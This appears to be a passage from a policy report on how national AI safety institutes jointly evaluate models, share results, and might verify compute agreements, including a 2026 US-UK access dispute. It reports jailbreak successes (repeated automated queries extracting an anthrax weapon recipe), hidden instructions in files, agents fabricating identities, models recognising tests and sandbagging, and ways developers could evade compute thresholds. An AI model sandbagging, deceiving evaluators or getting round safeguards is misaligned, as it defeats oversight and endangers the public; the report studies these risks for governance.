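The American team got a higher figure because it spent more time getting the best out of the model, not because any team made a mistake. The other two teams' results were closer to what an ordinary user would see. A government worried about misuse would want the higher figure, because a determined criminal would also spend time improving the prompt.

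The pilot fits the theory quite well. Three institutes with no obligations to one another found the source of a disagreement within weeks. But they did it by sharing their code and logs. That is easy with a public model and school maths questions, and much harder with an unreleased model and questions about pathogens.

### Who does the grading

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, described in Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, so the exercise shows more about differences between graders than between laboratories. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether the computing set-up affected the results.

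*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes then graded the same answers.

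Human graders rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers.

In Japan's results, the AI judge marked 41 of one model's 400 Japanese answers as unacceptable, while human graders marked 81, including the same 41. The model therefore scored about 90% with the judge and 80% with the human graders. The judge typically missed answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

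The human grades were also an imperfect standard. Most languages had only a few graders, and the Japanese graders could see the AI judge's verdicts and which model had produced each answer. French and English graders reached opposite verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection. Canada's Cantonese graders noted that a copyright question about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested misuse in their country, where the poem's copyright expired in 2016. Because laws and customs differ, some disagreements between countries would remain even if every grader were careful.

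The findings have reached companies, though companies have no obligation to use them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, cites the exercise in a brief on how jailbreaks work across languages.

### Agents, settings and broken tasks

More can go wrong in testing AI agents because they act through software tools. In the fraud and data-leak strand of the third exercise, the institutes gave two agents simulated tools and graded everything they did. One task, for example, asked an agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. The stronger agent passed about 46% of tasks on average across languages and the weaker one 23%. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judges disagreed with the human graders more often than in the multilingual test. One judge differed from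 them on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%.

An agent could also pass in two ways, by refusing a harmful request or by safely completing a harmless one. The French institute therefore recommended separate pass rates for each kind of task.

Canada's graders also found that agents were sometimes better in Farsi than in English at resisting malicious instructions hidden in files. The graders suspected that the agents' Farsi was too poor for them to carry out the instructions. If so, the models would become less safe as their Farsi improved.

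Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking strand, which tested whether two openly available models could break into practice systems and find hidden strings of text. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes this work as one of the Office's technical contributions to the Network. The three institutes first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups matched. Each then changed different settings and kept everything else constant.

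| What changed | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Very large. In one set of runs the better model solved 68% of attempts on InterCode and 11% on Cybench |
| Temperature, which controls how random the output is | The better model's InterCode score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings, while the other model changed little |
| Token limit, doubled from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost none |
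| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Removing a programming tool | Small, because the models found workarounds, but they used many times more tokens |
| Extra reasoning instructions or a worked example | No clear gain |

The report's closing summary attributes the temperature effect to the wrong model, contradicting the report's charts and statistical analysis. The slip is small, but it would have misled a government that read only the summary.

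Faults in the tests themselves contributed to some failures. One task's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A better agent could often have worked around these faults, so they do not explain every failure, but the scores probably understate what the models could do.

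The Singapore and South Korea institutes followed up with a smaller joint test. *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AISI, 2026) examined whether agents could complete everyday multi-step jobs, such as customer service, without leaking sensitive data. According to a Singapore AISI paper on the same risk, the Network's agent test prompted the work because agents had struggled with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them.

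### Why two laboratories get different scores

Two institutes that test the same model on the same benchmark can get different results because they may be running slightly different versions of it. Companies that host a model sometimes compress it to save money, a process known as quantisation, or limit how much text it can take in.

The institutes may also prompt a model with different instructions or numbers of worked examples, as they did on SQuAD 2.0. Translation can change the question itself. In the multilingual test, an English prompt about forging someone's handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it, which sounds much more innocent.

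The model then generates its answer one token at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one. At a temperature of zero, the software picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures give unlikely tokens a better chance. Other settings exclude the least likely tokens, which may be why temperature had so little effect on one model in the hacking strand. Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can produce different answers because of how the host's computers process many requests together.

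Agents also need tools, a working environment and a token budget. After the run, each institute has to decide which answers are correct and how to combine several attempts into one score.

That last decision can matter most. Suppose two institutes each give the same model 100 hacking tasks and ten attempts at each task. The model solves 30 easy tasks in 90% of attempts and 40 medium tasks in 20%, and it never solves the 30 hard tasks.

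Institute A reports the average share of attempts that succeed. The easy tasks contribute 0.30 × 90 = 27 points and the medium tasks 0.40 × 20 = 8 points, for a score of 35%.

Institute B counts a task as solved if at least one of the ten attempts succeeds. The model will solve practically all 30 easy tasks. It fails a medium task ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so it should solve about 36 of the 40 medium tasks. Institute B therefore reports a score of 66%.

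Now suppose that ten of the medium tasks contain a wrong file name and nobody can solve them.

| | Institute A: average over attempts | Institute B: solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks work | 35% | 66% |
| Ten medium tasks are broken | 33% | 57% |

The same fault lowers Institute A's score by two points and Institute B's by nine. Scores also vary by chance. If the institutes used identical methods but tried each task only once, their scores would differ by more than three points on average. With ten attempts per task, the average difference would fall to about one point.

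Both institutes in the example are right. A security agency should care about Institute B's figure because a hacker can try again after a failure, while a company that wants a reliable assistant should care about Institute A's. A government that receives a single figure from a partner needs to know which kind it is.

### What the members have agreed

On 13 February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which it had discussed in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets them out. The members agree that evaluators should:

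- decide what they are testing for before they start
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- match the set-up to the purpose, such as measuring best performance or ordinary use
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
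- consider different languages and cultures

Few professional evaluators would object to any of this, but members had not settled several other questions. These were whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to prioritize when money is short, how much information to share, how to test a whole AI product instead of just the model inside it, and how flexible a report template should be. A fixed template would be the simplest way to let one government use another's results.

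The United States has strongly influenced the points the Network agreed on. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that these points reflect much of the American centre's work, and that the centre takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. This roughly fits Verdier's account, which predicts that the best-equipped member will set most of the terms.

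The Network's July 2026 guidance also builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the document's practices are voluntary, and that NIST published a first draft in January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. The July guidance links to that first draft.

Much of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) deals with problems that the joint tests exposed. It advises evaluators to run each question several times, compare an AI judge's verdicts with human ones, and record the model version, the hosting company and all settings. It also recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating large gaps, a check that might have caught Singapore's low maths score in 2024.

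An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the score goes up may end up with a prompt that suits only those questions. The guidance therefore suggests splitting a benchmark into three separate parts: a handful of questions for exploring, typically 70 to 80% for tuning the prompt and settings, and 20 to 30% used only for the final score.

To make results comparable, the guidance requires evaluators to score answers in the same way, but it lets them generate answers differently when they want to find a model's best performance. This is sensible because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. But two institutes could follow the guidance and still get scores nine points apart, which was the gap between Britain and the United States on SQuAD 2.0.

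The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, experiments on how much a model helps people carry out a task, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. For now, it also leaves out agents. Governments that fear AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons would need several of the things it omits.

### From guidance to an international standard

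The Network's guidance has no formal status. A testing method usually gets formal status through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have a joint committee on AI. The committee's voting members are national standards bodies, so an AI safety institute has to work through its country's delegation.

Singapore has started down this route by proposing a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The committee was due to discuss it in Singapore in April 2026, at a meeting expected to draw more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). According to w.media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026), the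 proposal builds on a Singaporean testing guide, the Starter Kit. The Network's July guidance cites the same guide.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* gives the proposal's full designation as ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8. "AWI" stands for approved work item, which means the committee has accepted the project. "TS" stands for technical specification, a type of document used in fields that are still developing. A technical specification can later become a full standard. Experts draft the text, national bodies comment on it, and publication needs a two-thirds vote in the committee. This commonly takes a couple of years, and by then the models the proposal was written for will be out of date.

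The United States has a similar plan. NIST has published an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text meant to speed up the work of standards bodies. NIST wants the draft to fit with existing and future ISO/IEC standards.

The formal route has an advantage over the Network because China takes part. TechNode Global lists China among the countries expected at the April meeting. A Chinese laboratory could therefore adopt the same testing method as a British one.

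ISO and IEC standards are voluntary too, but governments can give them force. A law can refer to a standard, as bank regulators did with the Basel rules, or a public buyer can require it in a contract. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows officially recognised European standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, and European bodies often adopt ISO texts. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must also base technical regulations for products on international standards where suitable ones exist, although it is less clear how this applies to AI models that companies offer online.

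Even a binding testing standard would leave the most important decisions open. It could specify how to measure a model's hacking ability without requiring any company to submit its model, any institute to share the result, or any government to act on a bad one. The joint tests avoided these decisions because the pilot published scores only for a model anyone could already download, and the two later reports did not link any score to a named model.

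### When the model recognises the test

Evaluators assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. That assumption is becoming less reliable because newer models show more signs of recognising when someone is testing them.

The Network met this problem in its agent test. One task required an agent to invent a false identity and apply for an American Social Security number. The agent did so, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Graders found at least two such cases for one model in English and five for the other. Unrealistic tools revealed that some tasks were tests, but this agent seemed to recognize the test without such a clue.

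A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. An agent that treats the task as a game may do something it would refuse to do for a real customer, and so look more dangerous than it is. A model can also behave better under test, or hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) notes that the latest International AI Safety Report cites evidence of some models underperforming in safety tests. Evaluators can't tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

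Under the July guidance, evaluators should report any sign that a model has recognised that it is being tested. The guidance also warns that a model may recognise this without mentioning it, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

Common methods could make the tests less reliable. As with the Basel capital ratio, an error in a shared measure can spread, in this case to every institute that uses the same recognisable test. Published questions and formats also end up in the data that developers use to train the next models. Institutes can prevent this by keeping their questions private, but each additional partner that receives a private test makes a leak more likely.

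## Shared results, access to models, and the dispute of 2026

The Network's joint tests produced no score for any named model before that model's release. A government that worries about a new model can test it or rely on a partner's tests. In 2026 the United States limited both options, and in September it asked two American developers to withhold their new models from Britain until American agencies had tested them.

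### What institutes could share

An institute loses little by sharing its testing software. Britain publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Test questions are riskier to share because they can leak into training data. Techniques for getting dangerous answers out of models are also risky to share because criminals can use them.

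Sharing scores raises commercial problems. A developer may not want competitors to learn how good its next model is, and a poor safety score could drive customers away. If just one of nine partners leaked a score, an institute could lose access to the next model.

Test findings can themselves be dangerous. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes how testers at the British institute asked a chatbot for the ingredients of a weapon made from anthrax. When it refused, they sent it thousands of automated questions until it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the system, which was sensible for a newspaper, but a partner government would need the name to address the problem.

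Access to unreleased models is the most valuable thing an institute has, but the institute usually has no right to share it. National security also discourages sharing. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can find them in any government's systems, so each government would like to repair its own before others get the model. A government may also want the model for its own spies.

### Two proposals about openness

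Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what information to share. They would check whether the information might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could speed up AI development or endanger national security. If neither risk applies and sharing would be useful, they should share the information with the whole Network. If either risk applies, they should withhold it for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases individually.

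| Default | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share with the Network | Lessons from running an institute, standards for testing and for managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case | Early research results, detailed test methods, forecasts of future abilities, test results for models already released |
| Withhold for now | Test results for unreleased models, access to those models, companies' reports of cyber incidents, model weights and other trade secrets |

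Thurnherr argues for sharing mostly from self-interest. If institutes agree on standards, American and British companies face fewer conflicting demands, and developers have less reason to move to countries with lax rules. More institutes can also work on the same research problems without duplicating effort. But Thurnherr warns against too much agreement, because a young field needs several teams to check important results independently.

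The ratings are judgements by Thurnherr, who admits that the categories are broad and should be split further. The ratings are still a useful guide to what two well-placed members would rationally offer the others. That is not much, because Thurnherr's defaults rule out sharing test results before release and leave sharing afterwards to be decided case by case. The Network would reliably get only the kinds of material its members have already exchanged, such as standards and software.

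In 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute adopted the opposite default, openness with an exception for hazardous details. Under this approach an institute has to justify what it withholds, whereas under Thurnherr's framework it has to meet two conditions before it shares anything. The difference would matter most in the middle row of the table. If a model already on sale had a worrying hacking score, the Canadian approach would favour disclosure, and Thurnherr's would leave the institute to weigh its relationship with the developer. Openness is also easier for Canada, since most of the leading developers are American and its institute probably holds fewer of their secrets.

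Mahasenan (2026), in *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*, reported on 10 June that the White House, citing national security, had told the American testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The centre would go on testing but send its results through internal government channels. According to Gizmodo, some officials also thought that a new executive order had given another group work that the centre was already doing. The centre could still have briefed its foreign partners privately, but members of the network that had relied on its published reports, as the smaller ones may well have done, lost that source.

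### How an institute gets a model to test

Developers give access to their models under voluntary agreements, each between one company and one government. The British institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, and worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. By May 2026 it had renegotiated them and signed others with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). None of these agreements gives the Network access to models or test results.

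The closest two members have come to pooling their access was in late 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. They had signed a memorandum that April planning to work together on testing. Both exercises covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model the American team had tried. In the Claude exercise, the American team also tested safeguards and got around them in most cases.

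The two institutes published their reports in November and December, after the models were already on sale. The other members' governments learned the results when the public did, unless the two institutes had briefed them privately. The late-2024 tests show that two institutes can share an unreleased model when both governments and the developer want them to, but nobody had promised that this would continue.

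The terms of access can also limit what a tester finds out. In the best-documented recent example, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, under an unpaid agreement, to see how well it could do AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR the scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let it interview a member of staff. METR also had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests. It drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. A partner government reading that summary would be relying heavily on the company's own figures.

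In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order allowing federal agencies to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, as Newsday (2026) reported. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as an exclusive preview before any other "trusted partner" sees the model. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. Companies take part voluntarily, at least formally.

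The American review covers only closed models, which stay under their developers' control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Any institute can download and test an open model, so the review applies to exactly the models that other governments cannot examine without permission.

### From the June cut-off to the October reversal

On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the British institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The United States had already shown that this access guaranteed little. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign users over a security flaw. In the same Lords debate, a peer complained that Trump had given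 Anthropic less than 90 minutes to do so.

According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had fixed the problem, but the American testing centre and the National Security Agency judged the first fixes inadequate. Agency heads then gradually approved further changes, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), and the models returned on 1 July.

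Meanwhile, the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observed that the administration was now regulating powerful AI in a way it had earlier indicated it would not. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government was approving the lists of partners allowed to use the two companies' restricted models. The White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

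On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1. It had given the model to American vetting organisations but not to the British institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the government to widen access. Britain's Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and others. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, also reported that the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra that same week. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

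On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the Politico report the next day. The two companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to these releases and called it the second blow to the institute in a month. Neither company commented publicly.

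On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give the British institute early access without going against the White House, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the change followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and also covered Google DeepMind.

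The American side gave two reasons. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) noted that the government also wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, which is a reasonable concern about a model that is unusually good at hacking. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reported that Trump had also complained of "globalist" organisations interfering with American models. Unlike the two security arguments, which justify delaying Britain's access, Trump's complaint would justify denying it permanently.

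British ministers defended early access on the grounds that it let the institute identify risks in advance, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Chatham House had made a similar argument for access in general in July, saying that defenders everywhere can use such models and that regulators need to know what the models can do. Developers also benefit when a skilled tester finds a problem before their customers do.

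The British institute tested Astra in the week of its release, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this was the policy for every new model. Perhaps American agencies had finished with Astra first, or officials applied the policy unevenly. It is also unclear when the White House first made its request. Anthropic had left the institute out more than three weeks before anybody reported it, so the company may have acted on an early request or guessed what the government wanted.

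### What the other members had to lose

Before the dispute, Britain had early access to models, which most of the Network never had. The reports on the September request name no other foreign institute, which suggests that no other had comparable access to withdraw. Japan, Kenya and the rest had only ordinary customer access, and they lost it in June because the ban on foreign users applied in every member country except the United States.

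In September the institutes still had access to the ordinary product, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model with looser safeguards on subjects such as hacking and biology. Because Fable 5.1 was available for general use, any institute could have tested it as a customer and seen how the model behaved when the safeguards worked. To find out what a criminal could do after getting around them, an institute needed Mythos 5.1.

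The EU's AI Office was the only member with strong legal powers of its own, but those powers give it no general right to test a model before release, and they may not apply at all to a version provided only to American organisations.

Other members also depend on Britain. On 13 October, two days after the reported reversal, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they agreed to share more information on the risks and abilities of advanced models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The partnership is less useful to Canada when Britain cannot get access to the models.

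### The dispute as a natural experiment

A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes one factor and leaves most others alone. Here, that factor was whether the developer's home government consented. The institute's staff, methods and lack of legal powers stayed much the same between June and October.

| Tester and model | Position of the American government | Result |
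|---|---|---|
| British institute, earlier Mythos and Fable models | No known objection to testing | Tested before release |
| British institute, OpenAI's Astra, early September | Unclear | Tested in the week of release |
| British institute, Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Coordinating with Anthropic on who could have it | Not tested before release |
| METR, Mythos 5.1, before 1 September | No known objection | Ten business days of access |
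| British institute, new models, 24 September | Asked developers to wait for American tests | Anthropic appeared to comply, while OpenAI's response is unclear |
| British institute, new models, from 11 October | Allowed sharing again | Developers free to resume |

The comparison with METR is the most informative because it involves the same model at the same time. Anthropic let METR evaluate the model, so the obstacle for the British institute was not a general fear of leaks or a shortage of time. But METR is American and looked only at AI research, while the British institute would presumably also have tested hacking and biology, the areas where the American government was most worried about security.

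Overall, the episode supports the prediction that members share least about unreleased models. It more strongly supports the prediction that voluntary access lasts only as long as the developer's government tolerates it. Before the summer of 2026, sceptics could only suspect that the British arrangement was this fragile.

This is still only one case, and other events could have contributed to the reversal. Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations on 22 September. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents, so the administration's view of AI safety was already shifting. The British government was about to announce tougher rules of its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from one newspaper report to another, but the gap was 40 days measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

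The dispute does not test the whole Network either, because the members finished their common guidance on evaluations over the same summer, with American help. Work on methods continued while access to models was intermittent, roughly as the distinction between coordination and cooperation problems predicts.

### Would a treaty have held?

A treaty requiring the United States to hand over new models would have been awkward to write, because the models belong to companies. The United States could instead have accepted a narrower duty not to stop developers from sharing models with other members' institutes. Developers had been sharing voluntarily for years, and a government can meet such a duty without passing a law. The September request would have violated it.

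However, treaties that affect security usually include a security exception. The main agreement on world trade lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The United States relied on this exception to defend its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. Trade panels rejected the argument in 2022, but the United States rejected their rulings and kept control of its policy. The case for such an exception is much stronger for a model that can break into computer networks than for steel, and American negotiators would almost certainly have insisted on one.

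Withdrawal clauses would have mattered less, because the dispute over British access ended long before a six-month notice period would have. The United States gave that much notice before leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, in November 2020.

| Treaty term | Likely effect in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A promise not to block voluntary sharing | The request would have been a breach, and Britain could have called it one |
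| The same promise with a security exception | The United States would probably have used the exception, but would have had to defend doing so |
| The home government tests first, and partners get the model within a fixed time | Britain would have waited, but with a known end date |
| Withdrawal on six months' notice | Almost none |

The fixed waiting period looks the most promising because it accommodates the reason American officials gave. If they only wanted to go first, a 30-day limit, as in the executive order, would have been a small concession, whereas if they really objected to foreign testers, they would have refused the clause or found a way around it. Two governments could also agree on a waiting period informally, and a breach would at least be obvious.

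An older dispute between the same two countries shows that a binding agreement can make sharing more durable. Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed at Quebec in 1943 to share work on the atomic bomb. Few members of Congress knew of this agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most of the sharing. Britain regained access through a binding agreement in 1958, after testing its own hydrogen bomb. That agreement commits the governments to exchange the classified information they jointly decide is necessary, so either can still refuse a request. It has nevertheless lasted for 68 years, under governments of different parties in both countries.

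The 1958 agreement made sharing lawful and routine, which the Quebec promise had not done. But Britain got the agreement only once it had something the Americans wanted. Its AI institute may be in a similar position, since its skill at testing is the best argument for giving it access to models. A treaty could protect such an exchange from a change of president or a hurried official, but it would do much less for a country with nothing to trade.

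### What the quick reversal is worth

Supporters of informal ties can point out that a minister's lobbying reportedly restored access in weeks, while a formal trade dispute takes years. Because the White House had made a request and not a legal order, it could drop the matter without repealing anything or admitting a breach. Lipson observed that governments can easily abandon informal promises, but they can also resume them just as easily.

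But speed matters differently for AI than for steel. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also holds for Mythos 5.1, the 40 days between its launch and the reversal were a fifth to a third of the time before anyone could download something comparable. Early testing is useful mainly because it gives defenders a head start, and Britain lost a good part of that head start.

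The reversal let developers share again, but it did not oblige them to or stop the White House from making the same request again. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access. They suggest it put more effort into work that does not depend on the latest models, such as supporting British testing companies and researching how to verify AI agreements. They think Britain could be an honest broker on verification because it is neither of the two AI superpowers.

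The ties that worked were between two governments, and the Network as a group played no reported part. Britain had a minister with access to Washington, a respected institute, and intelligence links with the United States going back to the Second World War. A member without those advantages could expect a slower answer or none.

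## Whether a network could verify compliance

The Network's joint tests cover only models that the institutes already have. An agreement that limited AI development would also need someone to find the models that developers withheld.

### Testing a model and checking that nothing is missing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into four jobs. Two concern computing that a developer has declared. Checkers must confirm that the models and their outputs came from the computation the developer reported, and that those models have the required properties, for example by running safety tests. The other two concern undeclared computing. Checkers must account for all the use of known data centres, and make sure that nobody has a hidden one.

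Safety institutes only test models for safety. An institute can find that a model refuses to help with bioweapons, but it cannot tell whether the company then put the same model on sale. The tests are also less reliable than they look if a model detects that it is being tested. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

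Governments are already making promises that nobody knows how to check. In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. Testing a model would not show whether either country was complying, because the promise concerns who gives the order.

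Most proposals for verification start with computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two of the reasons: checkers can measure it, and only a few companies have enough to train the most advanced models. Data and code are much easier to copy and hide.

Shavit set out the best-known early scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software on each AI chip would regularly save a snapshot of the model in training and log a short code computed from it, which would reveal any later change to the snapshot. Inspectors would then read the logs from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show that its declared training runs explained them. The check would run on neutral computers that both sides trusted. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues examined a wider set of methods, including energy monitoring, infrared images of buildings and inspections.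 Scher and Thiergart made a similar survey, later published as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

The readiness ratings below mostly follow Baker and colleagues and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 mechanisms.

| Method | What it can expose | Readiness | Right of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Reports that contradict other evidence | In use | Not needed, but companies need a legal duty to report |
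| Chip accounting | Chips that have gone missing or moved | Close to ready | Needed only to audit the records |
| Hardware records of computing use | What known chips were computing | Designs and small pilots | Needed to install and guard the equipment |
| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present and working | Ready | Needed |
| Whistleblowers | Anything the staff know about, including hidden sites | Ready, with uncertain results | Not needed, but staff need legal protection |
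| Intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | In use | Not needed |

### Declarations and chip accounting

A declaration gives inspectors a claim to check, but it doesn't prove compliance by itself. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, developers have extra duties if they use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a general-purpose model. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' self-reported figures and had no independent way to check them.

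A developer can also get around a threshold without lying. It can train a very large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. It might also divide one training run into many. Ansari cites an analysis by the American think tank RAND, which found that the 5.8 × 10²³ calculations used to train BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could in theory pass as 58 separate runs of 10²².

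Chip accounting is harder to cheat because chips are physical and very few factories make the best ones. Owners would report which chips they have and where to a registry, and each sale would require an update. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a registry in under a year.

Governments could then check the records remotely. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most about 100 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the owner may have routed the signal indirectly.

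Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that a server network for checking chips' locations would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Engineers have tried a rough version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method cannot locate chips stored in a warehouse, because chips must be running and connected to reply. An owner with a fast private line could also make a chip seem to be somewhere else.

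Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random by serial number and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to an American embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to meet the deadline. Inspectors would not have to enter a data centre, and the disruption would be small. In one study of 1,056 advanced chips, the operator already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

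These checks work only for registered chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether a developer could avoid them by spreading a training run over many small sites. That is less efficient than using one large site and takes more chips overall, so a registry that covers most chips is hard to evade this way. Smuggled chips and unregistered older ones would weaken the registry.

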